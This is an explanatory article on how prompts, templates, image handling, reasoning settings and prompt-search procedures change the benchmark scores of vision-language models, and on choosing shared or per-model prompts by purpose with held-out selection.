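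The override makes sense for reproducing a developer's published figures, since the developer probably used a similar prompt. It is less suitable for comparing models under one prompt. According to VLMEvalKit's contributor guide, *Develop new Benchmark / MLLM*, anyone who adds a model can include custom prompts for it. Developers have more reason to write a good prompt for their own model than anyone has to write one for an older competitor.

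A third toolkit, lmms-eval, gives each benchmark a configuration file that sets the generation settings, a version number and the type of output, according to its *Task Configuration*. By default the model writes a reply, but a task can use the probabilities of the answers instead, which can change how models rank. The file can also hold prompt text for particular models, so lmms-eval users face the same question about overrides. lmms-eval's developers describe multimodal evaluation as fragmented, with inconsistent post-processing.

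Two toolkits can therefore give the same model different scores because they use different prompts, output types or scoring rules. The size of the gap will depend on the model and the benchmark. An evaluator can quickly check the prompts by running a few dozen items through both toolkits and comparing the exact text each one sends. If the texts match, the evaluator can look for the cause in the settings or the scorer.

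### One model, two published scores

Two research groups tested Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B on MMBench in 2026, and both asked for direct answers without step-by-step reasoning. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) were studying damaged images and first measured accuracy on clean ones. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) needed a baseline for a new way of running models.

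| | Saxena and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 84.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 85.4% |

The two studies report almost the same score for Gemma, but their scores for Qwen differ by six points. Qwen leads Gemma by 4.9 points in Saxena and colleagues' study and trails it by 1.3 points in Zhu and colleagues' study. The deficit could easily be noise, since Zhu and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.5 to 2 points for these scores. Qwen's lead is probably real for Saxena and colleagues' setup, because they used 869 items, which gives each score a standard error of about one point.

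The prompt may not be the cause, since the groups could also have used different items, image processing or marking rules. But another of Zhu and colleagues' results suggests that their direct prompt suits Qwen3-VL-8B badly. With that prompt, the model scored 31.8% on M3CoT, a benchmark of multi-step visual reasoning, which is 15 points below the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### What a benchmark's name leaves out

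Disclosure would settle many such questions. Three studies of MMMU-Pro show how much can vary behind one benchmark's name.

| | MMMU-Pro's creators | Ismithdeen and colleagues | Saxena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the items | Up to ten options, plus a version inside screenshots | Four options and ten options | Ten options |
| Prompt | One direct, one step-by-step | 59 of their 61 prompts (the other two are for video) | Direct |
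| Main score | The higher of the two | Trimmed mean, alongside the baseline | Score under the direct prompt |

Each study states these choices, so a careful reader can avoid confusing the figures, but a test can still be difficult to reproduce. Saxena and colleagues describe their MMMU-Pro sample as 532 items, or 20% of the benchmark, but 532 is about 31% of the 1,730 items in the ten-option version. A published list of item numbers would resolve this.

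With a proprietary model, outsiders depend on the company for most of this information. The score alone can't supply any of the following:

| Detail | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Full prompt and system message | Either may allow reasoning or fix the form of the reply |
| Reasoning budget | A larger budget can raise the score without any change in the prompt |
| Tools | A model that can crop and enlarge an image has an easier task |
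| Image resolution | Small details may vanish before the model processes the image |
| Number of attempts | Averaging, voting and keeping the best attempt give different scores |
| Scorer | An exact match and a model judge can mark the same reply differently |

The number of attempts can change a score more than most prompts do. Suppose a model has an independent 70% chance of getting each item right on each attempt, and the evaluator runs it three times:

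average of the attempts = 70%

majority of the three correct = 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%

at least one correct = 1 − 0.3³ = 97%

If one company reports the average score across several attempts and another scores the majority-vote answer, two equally good models will appear eight points apart. A footnote stating the number of attempts isn't enough unless it also explains how the company combined the results.

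### Why the same text is not the same test

Even if every evaluator disclosed everything and sent the same words, their tests would still differ, because each model would turn those words into a different input.

Some of the difference comes from chat templates. The documentation for lm-evaluation-harness, the text-model toolkit from which lmms-eval grew, separates the layout of a question from the chat template that wraps it in markers. A shared protocol can standardize the layout but not the markers, because most models would then receive symbols they never learned to treat as markers. The toolkit can also add a system message or begin the model's reply with words such as "The answer is:". Evaluators can always do this with an open model, but a company's interface may not allow it.

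The position of the image matters because, in most current language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The model's representation of the photograph of the bus stop can therefore depend on the question only if the question comes first. Some chat templates fix the image's position, and others leave it to the evaluator.

Models also process the image itself in different ways. Rosenthal and colleagues sort their seven models into three groups:

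- LLaVA-1.5 receives one reduced copy of the whole image.
- Gemma-3, LLaVA-OneVision, Phi-3.5 and Phi-4 receive a view of the whole image plus detailed crops.
- Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL receive the whole image at high resolution.

Shrinking images may not matter much on A-OKVQA, where they average about 580 by 480 pixels, but images in HRBench-4K average about 4,000 by 3,500. If a model shrinks the longer side of a 4,000-pixel-wide image to 400 pixels, a newspaper 100 pixels wide becomes 10 pixels wide and its headline is unreadable. So when two models receive the same file and question, only one may have the detail it needs to answer.

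Saxena and colleagues kept the text fixed, altered the images in 133 ways, and tested nine models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families with direct prompts. On MMBench, the worst alteration for each model lowered its score by 26 to 34 points, and resampling and geometric distortion did the most damage. These are extreme cases, and a provider's routine resizing is unlikely to have a similar effect. Of the mildest versions of the alterations, about 65% to 90% lowered a model's score by no more than a point, but the worst lowered it by up to 10.8 points, so it would be unwise to assume that unseen resizing is harmless.

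For video, evaluators must also choose how many frames to give the model. VLMEvalKit can sample eight frames per video or one frame per second, so a one-minute clip becomes either 8 images or 60. The eight frames may entirely miss a five-second action, such as a man folding away his newspaper. Giving every model the same eight frames removes this difference in input, but may hold back models that can use many more.

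Other differences come from settings that providers control. Rosenthal and colleagues could turn off random sampling because their models were open. Some reasoning models from Anthropic and OpenAI don't accept a temperature setting, so an evaluator can't match them to a model running at temperature 0. Reasoning budgets are also hard to match. One interface may take a number of tokens and another a named level of effort, and "high" effort may not mean the same amount of work at two companies. Even the same number of tokens wouldn't cover the same amount of text, because tokenisers split text differently.

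Even with open models, whoever writes a protocol has to decide whether to ask for reasoning. Zhu and colleagues ran the same models with both kinds of prompt:

| | MMStar, direct | MMStar, step by step | M3CoT, direct | M3CoT, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.0% | 58.6% | 47.2% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.1% | 66.7% | 31.8% | 65.9% |

The older model scores higher on both benchmarks with the direct prompt, and the newer one scores higher on both with the step-by-step prompt. The direct scores on MMStar have standard deviations of about six points, so the older model's lead there is uncertain. The 15-point lead on M3CoT is much harder to dismiss. No technical standard can settle which prompt to use, because the two prompts measure different things.

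### How training ties a model to a template

Developers also influence which prompts suit a model when they train it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is now a common way to improve reasoning. The model writes several replies to a question, a program checks them, and training makes replies like the rewarded ones more likely. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, argue that the usual reward encourages a model to depend on its training template. That reward has two parts, each either 0 or 1:

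reward = (reply in the required format) × (answer correct)

A right answer in the wrong format earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. While a model often gets the format wrong, much of the variation in its rewards concerns format rather than content. If format and correctness are independent, the part that concerns correctness is:

share = (1 − c) / (1 − f × c)

Here f is the share of replies in the right format and c is the share with the right answer. If c is 60%, the result is 57% when half the replies follow the format and 93% when 95% do.

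Training on one template creates another problem. If every training prompt asks for the answer in a box, a model that follows whatever format the prompt requests will earn the same rewards as a model that always boxes its answer. The two can be told apart only with a new template, such as one that asks for "Answer: B" on the last line.

Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on either one prompt template or five. They tested each version on its usual template and on prompts drawn from up to 15 templates with the same meaning. The table shows how many percentage points the score changed when the template changed. MathVista contains mathematics questions with figures, and PathVQA contains questions about pathology images.

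| Model | Extra training | MathVista | PathVQA | Mean of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | +1.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| | One template | −4.4 | −6.7 | −2.9 |
| | Five templates | −0.7 | −2.6 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| | One template | −1.6 | −1.8 | −1.3 |
| | Five templates | +0.3 | −2.6 | −0.9 |

Whether training appears to improve Qwen2.5-VL-7B depends on the template used to test it. On PathVQA, the version trained on one template scores 48.1% with that template, compared with 43.0% for the original model, but with the varied templates it scores 41.4%, compared with 42.4%. On MathVista, it leads by 1.7 points with the training template and trails by 3.9 with the varied ones. A developer who tested only with the training template would report an improvement that users with other prompts might not get.

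Compared with training on one template, training on five reduced the average loss for both models, but Qwen3-VL-8B's losses were slightly larger on three of the seven benchmarks. Its average improvement of 0.4 points is also well within the 1.5 points that Tang and colleagues treat as inconclusive. On a set of olympiad physics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored lower after training on five templates (21.5%) than after training on one (27.1%), both measured with the training template.

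Tang and colleagues' own method combines the five templates with a reward that separates wrong answers from unreadable ones and training that slightly perturbs the model's representation of the instruction. With this method, the average losses fell to 0.1 and 0.5 points. The researchers acknowledge that their tests don't show whether either the reward or the perturbation is needed beyond the extra templates. They also tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the largest models is unknown.

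Sadrieh's master's thesis on text-only models, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), offers one explanation of why simply mixing templates has limited success. It examines gradients, which determine how training adjusts each parameter. In models trained on several phrasings of the same task, 57% of the trainable parameters were pushed in opposite directions by at least two phrasings. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their total size.

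Sadrieh's methods reduce this conflict by keeping only the adjustments that agree with the majority. If three phrasings give one parameter the adjustments +4, +3 and −1, the ordinary average is 2. Dropping the −1 raises it to 3.5. Before this step, the methods also discard some adjustments, either the smallest or a random selection. When training updated every parameter, the methods nearly halved the variation in results on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Whether they would work on questions with images is unknown.

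The thesis also reports that, on average, 54% of the variation on individual examples came from the interaction between a phrasing and a particular example. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for every example. If multimodal models behave the same way, a standards body couldn't solve the problem by finding one wording that suits all questions.

### NIST's blind tests

One way to get a common prompt is for a neutral organisation to run the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched such a programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in 2026. NIST (2026) invites outside groups to supply unpublished datasets and developers to submit models, then runs the models on the same data with the same metrics. Because the data are unpublished, a model can't have trained on them. Participation is voluntary, and NIST promises in its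 *FAQs* that results will be public. Testing began in August 2026 with three tasks for multimodal models.

| Test | Images per trial | Trials | Required answer | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | 1 | 641 | Probabilities of no dot, one dot or two dots | Fixed |
| Human genome variant curation | 1 | 10,000 | Whether all the listed variants are correct | Specific to each trial |
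| Public safety event recognition | 3 | 3,000 | Yes or no | Fixed |

The test specifications set the prompt and include no option for a developer to substitute another. In the genome test, the text changes between trials only because it lists different variants to check. The public safety test also avoids the problem of video sampling by giving each model three chosen frames, which show the start, middle and end of the event if there is one.

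NIST describes what each prompt should ask, but the specifications don't print the wording. They also leave out the system message, the reasoning budget and the handling of image size. In NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026), the wording could matter a great deal because of the metric:

cost = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

A model that misses every event has a cost of 1. With only 3,000 trials, each false alarm adds at least 0.66, so two false alarms result in a higher cost than missing every event. A phrase that made a model slightly more likely to answer yes could ruin its result. A prompt that doesn't mention the heavy penalty for false alarms could do the same if a rival model happens to be less likely to answer yes by default.

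In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed a single entry, "Example Model 1", an open model from autumn 2025. Its error rate in the genome test was 56%, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 57%. Always giving the same answer would produce 50%. In the quantum dot test its mean squared error was 0.27, with an interval of 0.24 to 0.30. A model that gave every state a probability of one third would do better, since by the formula in NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026) its error could be at most:

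((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) / 3 = 0.22

The model may be bad at these tasks, and NIST deliberately chose difficult regions of the genome. But results that are reliably worse than always giving the same answer can also come from a misread question or a scoring fault. Nobody outside NIST can tell these explanations apart without the prompt and the model's replies.

### Which obstacles could be removed

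Some of the obstacles are technical. As long as developers build models with different chat templates, tokenisers and image encoders, a protocol can at most require that every model gets the same words, the same image file and its own correct chat template.

Temperature and reasoning settings are mostly product decisions, so providers could offer evaluators a fixed mode with documented limits. They may have good reasons to refuse, such as the cost of maintaining it, but a shared protocol would not require inventing anything.

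Standardizing labels, separators and instructions is a coordination problem. The five benchmarks in the table could all use uppercase letters with full stops and line breaks. However, if maintainers change a benchmark's layout, its new scores can't be compared with its older ones. Each team therefore has a reason to keep its own format, even if everyone would prefer a common one.

Companies also have little incentive to disclose how they prompted a model. Readers may discount a score if the company says it used its best prompt and a majority vote, so it is safer to report only the score. There is also a reasonable argument for keeping the prompts in an official test secret. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who knew the test's single template could train on it and gain several points that would not carry over to other prompts. NIST could limit that risk by publishing the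 wording after a round of testing, or by drawing prompts from a larger set.

Keeping better records would require the least agreement. An evaluation toolkit already has the final prompt when it queries the model, so it could save the text, image size and settings with almost no extra work. NIST does a simple version of this in a separate pilot test of code generation, where it gives participants fixed prompts and has them label every output with a prompt number, using 0 for the fixed prompts.

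## Deciding whether models should share a prompt

An evaluator who records every prompt must still decide whether all the models should receive the same one. This choice can determine which model scores higher. *TP-Eval* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows this with the MMT-Bench task of telling whether the person in a photo is wearing a helmet. The table gives the accuracy of two small open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and DeepSeek-VL-7B, under three prompts.

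| Prompt | Text | LLaVA | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | "Is the person in the picture wearing a helmet?" | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| h2 | An instruction to evaluate whether the person has "adequate headgear" that provides safety and visibility | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| h3 | Nearly the same words as h2, as a yes-or-no question | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Prompt h1 is the benchmark's original prompt. The conference version of the paper, *TP-Eval* (2025), reports the same scores, and LLaVA's score of 0.65 also appears in a second table as the starting point for a prompt search.

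DeepSeek leads by 14 points under h1 and h3, but LLaVA leads by 27 points under h2. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, because tasks in MMT-Bench typically have about 180 test items, which would give each score a standard error of 2 to 4 points.

No single row shows which model is better, because each row compares the models under only one wording. Counting wins doesn't show it either. DeepSeek wins two of the three rows, but LLaVA would probably have won two if Xie and colleagues had printed another prompt like h2 in place of h3.

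The prompts also differ in task as well as wording, since h2 requires a judgement of whether the headgear is adequate and h1 doesn't. That can't explain DeepSeek's drop to 0.61, because h3 requires the same judgement and DeepSeek scores highest there. Scoring might explain part of the drop. An instruction to evaluate something invites a longer reply than a yes-or-no question does, and GPT-4o mini had to extract the answer from whatever the model wrote.

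### Four scores for each model

In the notation A(m, p), an evaluator can summarise the helmet results in four ways:

fixed score = A(m, h1)

average score = (A(m, h1) + A(m, h2) + A(m, h3)) / 3

best score = A(m, p\*), where p\* is the prompt that a stated search selects for model m

worst score = the lowest of A(m, h1), A(m, h2) and A(m, h3)

The search here consists of trying the three prompts and keeping the best one for each model.

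| Score | LLaVA | DeepSeek | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.65 | 0.79 | Which model does better with exactly this text? |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.74 | Which does better if someone picks one of these prompts at random? |
| Best | 0.88 | 0.83 | Which does better after this much tuning for each model? |
| Worst | 0.65 | 0.61 | Which does better if each gets the prompt in the set that suits it least? |

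DeepSeek wins on the fixed score, LLaVA wins on the best and worst scores, and the averages are nearly equal (0.740 and 0.743). The best and worst rows each compare results from different prompts. For example, LLaVA's best prompt is h2 and DeepSeek's is h3.

Adding a prompt to the set affects two of the four scores in a predictable direction. The best score can only rise or stay the same, and the worst score can only fall or stay the same. Best or worst scores from prompt sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

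*State of What Art?* (2024), a study of older text-only models, argues that the purpose of an evaluation should determine the measure. It recommends the best score to people who are building one application around a fixed template, and the average to developers who are presenting a new model. For products in which users see and write the prompts, it proposes a combined score:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

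On the helmet task, the combined score is 0.757 for LLaVA and 0.758 for DeepSeek, another tie. The combined score can hide how much a model's performance varies between prompts. On a rhyming task in the same study, Falcon-Instruct-7B had a best score of 0.74 and an average of 0.17, for a combined score of 0.32. A model that scored 0.32 under every prompt would get the same result. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, avoids this problem by using the best and average scores alongside the combined score.

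### The case for a shared prompt

The main argument for a shared prompt is that if two runs differ only in the model, the evaluator can attribute a gap in the scores to the model. If the prompts also differ, they may cause part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists differences in setup, including the prompt, among the reasons that any two scores on the same benchmark are hard to compare.

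Sharing a prompt also stops an evaluator from helping one model more than another, deliberately or not. A company that tunes prompts for its own model but runs a competitor's on the default prompt gives its own model an advantage that readers may not be able to detect. *Wazobia Eval* (2026), a benchmark for Nigerian Pidgin, requires identical instructions so that scores reflect understanding rather than skill at prompt writing. Its pilot tested only GPT-5.5, so the rule has not yet been applied to a comparison between models.

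A shared prompt also takes little computation, because each model needs only one run. For each task, the search in *TP-Eval* tried up to 48 new prompts on about 20 examples each. That adds up to about 960 replies per model, about five times as many as the test itself requires.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a sensible shared prompt is often good enough. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) compares ordinary vision-language models with robot-control models. Replacing a question about an object's position with a robot-style command slightly lowered some of the ordinary models' scores, but the ordinary models stayed well ahead of most of the robot-control models on many kinds of knowledge. In *Indexing Multimodal Language Models for Large-scale Image Retrieval* (2026), the prompt's content mattered far more than its phrasing. A prompt that suited the task scored 54.4 on a measure of how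 highly a search ranks the relevant images. Five paraphrases scored close to that, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, while prompts written for unrelated subjects did poorly.

The weakness of the control argument is that the same prompt can suit some models better than others. A model trained on prompts in the same style has an advantage, as the tests of training templates in the previous section showed. This advantage can't be identified from the scores, and the comparison, though controlled, may be measuring familiarity with the prompt's format.

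Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing the shared prompt more carefully instead of accepting the benchmark's default. One option, based on a measure in *Evalita-LLM*, is to find the lowest score any model gets under each prompt and choose the prompt where that score is highest. The lowest scores on the helmet task are 0.65 under h1, 0.61 under h2 and 0.69 under h3, so h3 would be the shared prompt and DeepSeek would win by 14 points. The choice still depends on which models are compared. Adding a third model that did badly under h3 could change the shared prompt and therefore the gap between the first two.

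### The case for individual prompts

Xie and colleagues argue that any shared prompt, however well designed, will suit some models more than others, because the models differ in architecture and training. They define a model's true capability as its performance under its best prompt, reasoning that users also refine their prompts until they get what they want. They require the best prompt to be a slight modification of the original that keeps the task the same. A program tunes the prompt for each model, using the same search procedure every time.

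Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion for businesses. They distinguish model-centric evaluation, where the model should work with any prompt, from application-centric evaluation, where the prompt is tuned as part of the product. They optimised instructions for five language models from 2024 on eight text datasets, five of them internal business data. The rankings before and after optimisation had an average Kendall's tau of 0.23, so only about six in ten pairs of models kept their order. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place, so a buyer who had used the default prompt might have paid for a larger model unnecessarily.

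That tau probably overstates how much a buyer should worry. Optimisation helped little on OpenbookQA, where the models already did very well, yet the new ranking was almost unrelated to the original (tau = −0.11). Some of the rank changes must therefore involve models with nearly equal scores. Sadjoli and colleagues also ran each search only once, so they can't say how much the rankings would change if they repeated it.

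The helmet task is an extreme case too. Across all 83 MMT-Bench tasks that Xie and colleagues used, individual prompts raised the average scores by 2 to 4 points but did not change the ranking of their three models.

#### Would a user find the best prompt?

The claim that users refine their prompts is true of only some users. A developer who checks thousands of site photos for helmets can label a few dozen, try several prompts and keep the most accurate one. A person who asks about a single photo usually doesn't know the answer, so they can't tell which wording is most accurate. They may rephrase the question if the reply is vague or off topic, but a wrong answer that sounds confident gives them no reason to.

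The search can also find prompts that few people would type. LLaVA's best prompt in the table, h2, is meant to find out about a helmet, but it ends by asking for an evaluation of adequate headgear "to minimize interpretation ambiguity". A score of 0.88 therefore shows what the developer could get from LLaVA, but is a poor guide to what the person with one photo would get.

#### How hard did the evaluator search?

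A best score also depends on effort. These are LLaVA's scores on the helmet task at four stages:

| Prompt | LLaVA's score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 |
| Found by a search without examples from this task | 0.86 |
| h2 | 0.88 |
| Found by a search with about 20 examples | 0.92 |

Any of these could have been the "best" score if the search had stopped there, and a longer search might find something above 0.92. Calling the result the highest score found by a particular search would be safer than calling it the model's true capability. Comparing LLaVA's 0.92 with DeepSeek's 0.83 would also be unfair, since DeepSeek's figure comes from only three prompts. An evaluator who selects and scores prompts on the same items will overstate the result further, so the search needs its own set of items.

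Giving each model the same budget for finding a prompt doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, because the program that proposes new prompts may write in a style that one model handles better.

Models may not always need individual prompts. In *Ranking-PE* (2026), a study of chest conditions in medical images, prompts optimised for MedGemma-4B carried over well to a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B. On average, they beat prompts that a different search method had optimised for Qwen itself, so the quality of the search can apparently matter more than whether it used the model being tested. But prompts do not always transfer. When Xie and colleagues gave LLaVA and DeepSeek the prompts they had optimised for InternVL, both did worse. If prompts do transfer, an evaluator could tune one on a model outside the comparison and share it among the models being compared.

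### What goes into an average

An average over several prompts looks like a compromise, since every model gets the same texts and no single text decides the result. But whoever picks the prompts decides how much each style counts. In the helmet example, let w be the share of prompts that resemble h2, and divide the rest equally between h1 and h3:

DeepSeek's lead = 0.14 × (1 − w) − 0.27 × w

The averages are so close mostly because of how many prompts of each kind the set contains. The models tie when w is about 0.34, and the set in the table has w = 1/3. If the evaluator drops h2, DeepSeek leads by 0.81 to 0.67. If half the prompts resemble h2, LLaVA leads by about 6 points.

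An average across prompts is easier to defend when the rule for choosing the prompts is stated. *CreditAudit* (2026) requires each system-message template to express the same intent on every benchmark and to be a routine variation, not an attempt at sabotage. The second requirement would exclude the careless-student prompt used in the 61-prompt study.

Even under these rules, an average over prompts can mix the effects of wording and of how much room the model has to reason. In *CreditAudit*, for example, one intent asks for only the option letter, and another asks the model to be cautious and check its answer. An evaluator interested only in wording should keep the form of the reply the same across the set.

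Weighting prompts equally is also a choice, and it makes sense if the prompts represent wordings that an evaluator might equally well have used. If the average is meant to predict what users will experience, each prompt's weight should be proportional to how often people write similar prompts.

### What the official guidance recommends

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published advice directly relevant to whether models should share a prompt. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), this was the Network's first best-practice guidance.

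The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* divides comparability into scoring and generation. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. How strictly to standardise generation, which covers the prompt format and inference settings, depends on the purpose. To find out whether a prompt works better for a particular model, an evaluator should hold prompts and settings constant. An evaluator who wants to know what a model is capable of may need to elicit its best performance, since testing it with a prompt that works badly shows little about what it could do with a suitable one.

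The division is sound and resolves much of the disagreement between the two camps, because it separates a rule everyone can accept from a choice that must depend on the goal. However, neither of the Network's examples settles how to rank models on general ability, which is what most leaderboards do. Using the same scorer also doesn't guarantee comparable scoring, since exact matching can reject more right answers from one model than from another. Evaluators would catch this if they followed the Network's separate advice to check automated scoring against human judgement, and did so for each model.

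The Network also asks evaluators to approximate real use where they can, including the prompt format and style of interaction. When they refine prompts over several rounds, they should record what they changed, why, and how the results changed. The Network suggests average accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

The Network based its design principles on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's four principles for protocol design as comparability, external validity (how well results carry over to real use), cost control and performance optimisation. Comparability and performance optimisation can conflict, because comparability favours a shared prompt and optimisation favours tuning for each model. The draft also discusses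 prompt sensitivity and notes that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour.

The Princeton University researchers want NIST to make reliability a fifth principle, with repeated runs and reworded instructions. They tested 14 leading models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and found that the agents often handled real technical failures but had trouble when someone rephrased a request. They consider the problem more pervasive than the draft suggests. They tested only agents, so their results don't show how large the effect would be for questions about images.

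AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on January 30, 2026, with comments due by March 31, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version by early December. The Network's July guidance links to the January text. In November NIST released another evaluation draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but it covers a different kind of test. Evaluators can follow AI 800-2 voluntarily, but they should cite it as a draft.

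### Choosing by purpose

A company buying a model for a fixed application will use one template, so it should tune a prompt for each candidate and compare their scores on new items. Every candidate should get the same number of examples and the same prompt search. *Prompt Triage* (2025) does this for ten open models on medical images, with 500 training examples per task, and repeats it three times with different examples. The buyer should also consider later changes to the prompt. LLaVA would be the better choice for checking helmets with h2, but if a colleague simplified the prompt to h1, its accuracy would fall from 0.88 to 0.65. A buyer who can't change the template needs only each model's score with that template.

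Tests of general ability aren't tied to a single application, so there is less reason to tune prompts for each model and more reason to use the same prompts for all of them. Using a set of plain prompts that all ask for the same form of reply prevents one unlucky phrase from deciding the ranking. Also publishing the score under the benchmark's original prompt lets readers compare the results with older ones.

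To estimate the upper limit of a risky capability, the evaluator needs to know what each model can do, not which one is ahead. Someone who wants to misuse a model can keep trying prompts until one works, so a low score under a shared prompt could be falsely reassuring. The evaluator should therefore tune the prompt for each model. Unequal effort is acceptable here, and there is good reason to search longest when a score is close to a level that would cause concern. A low best score still shows only that the evaluator did not find a prompt that works.

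When an evaluation is meant for ordinary users, the prompts should come from real requests and the evaluator shouldn't tune them. Suppose one user in 20 writes something like h2 and the rest are split between h1 and h3. DeepSeek would then average 0.80 and LLaVA 0.68, even though DeepSeek's worst score is lower. The average and the worst score both matter to someone choosing a model for the public, because the average reflects most people's experience but can hide poor results for a small group.

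| Purpose | Prompts | Score to compare | Result on the helmet task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a model for a fixed application | Individual, with equal search effort | Best score on new items | LLaVA ahead, 0.88 to 0.83, if the scores hold on new photos |
| Ranking general ability | Shared set with one form of reply | Average, with the fixed score beside it | Tied at 0.74; DeepSeek ahead on the fixed score, 0.79 to 0.65 |
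| Estimating the upper limit of a risky capability | Individual, with as much search as the risk justifies | Best score found for each model, without ranking | At least 0.92 for LLaVA and 0.83 for DeepSeek |
| Assessing reliability for ordinary users | Shared set drawn from real requests | Average weighted by use, and worst score | DeepSeek ahead on average, 0.80 to 0.68, if h2 is rare; LLaVA ahead on the worst score, 0.65 to 0.61 |

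## Choosing prompts on held-out data

Tuning a prompt for each model makes sense when someone is buying a model for a fixed application or estimating the most a model can do. The tuned score is trustworthy only if the prompt was chosen without using the test items.

### The procedure in order

1. Divide the items into a selection set and a test set before running any model. Questions about the same image belong in the same set, so that a prompt can't profit from details of an image it will meet again. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a search on A-OKVQA that grouped its items by image in this way.
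2. Fix the search budget, meaning the number of candidate prompts per model, the number of selection items that score each one, and the program that writes them.
3. Generate the candidates. Include the benchmark's original prompt, so that the search can end where it began.
4. Score every candidate on the selection set, with the scorer and settings that the final test will use.
5. Freeze one prompt per model and write it down. If two prompts tie, keep the one closer to the original.
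6. Run the test set once and report the result, whatever it is.

Testing once means making one planned measurement, which can be an average of several runs if that was planned in advance. It rules out editing the prompt after seeing the test score and then running the test again. Anyone who does that has used the test items to select the prompt and needs new items for the test.

The split is needed because an evaluator who compares several prompts on the same data and keeps the highest score introduces bias. This differs from the usual reason for a split in machine learning. As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains, the model isn't learning the items, since nobody is training it.

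### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% under every one of 49 prompts, so that no prompt is better than another. The search in *TP-Eval* compares that many per task, the original and up to 48 new ones, on about 20 items. The standard error of each score is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 0.11, or 11 points

A typical prompt gets 12 of the 20 items right, but any one prompt has about a 5% chance of getting 16 or more right by luck. If luck strikes each prompt independently:

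chance that at least one of 49 gets 16 or more = 1 − 0.949⁴⁹ = 92%

On average, the best of the 49 prompts gets 16.7 items right, or 83%. On new items, it would score 60% like all the others, so an evaluator who reported 83% would overstate the model's accuracy by 23 points.

The independence assumption is unrealistic. All 49 prompts face the same 20 items, and rewordings of one instruction tend to get the same items right. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate the error that candidates share from the error peculiar to each one, since only the second kind helps one prompt beat another. For equally good prompts, their model reduces to:

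expected overstatement = k × √(d / 2n)

Here n is the number of selection items, and d is the share of items that one prompt gets right and another gets wrong. The factor k grows slowly with the number of prompts, from 1.03 for 4 prompts to 1.77 for 16 and about 2.24 for 49. For 49 prompts, the formula gives these overstatements in points:

| Items on which two prompts differ | n = 20 | n = 150 | n = 600 |
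|---|---|---|---|
| 48% (independent) | 25 | 9 | 4 |
| 20% | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| 10% | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The formula gives 25 points, compared with 23 from the exact calculation, because the normal approximation is rough with only 20 items. The problem is much smaller when the prompts are similar, but 11 points is still far more than most rewordings change a score.

Prompts differ in quality, so part of the top-scoring prompt's lead over the average candidate is usually real. If s is the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies and e is the standard deviation of the error specific to each prompt, the real share of the lead is s² / (s² + e²). With s at 5 points and e at 7, that share is about a third, so a prompt that beats the average candidate by 15 points on the selection set should beat it by about 5 on new items.

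More items help, but slowly. The number needed for a standard error of 2 points at 60% accuracy is:

n = 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.02² = 600

Halving the standard error again, to 1 point, would take 2,400.

### How large the inflation is in practice

Hu and Tang had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for text tasks, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a selection set, and then tested the final instruction on 600 unused items. With 16 selection items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the unused ones. With 256, it scored 1 to 5 points higher.

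They found the same in GEPA, a published prompt optimiser that rewrites an instruction after examining its failures. These are its gains in points when it selected prompts on 16 items:

| Task | Gain on the 16 selection items | Gain on 600 unused items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (types of customer request) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

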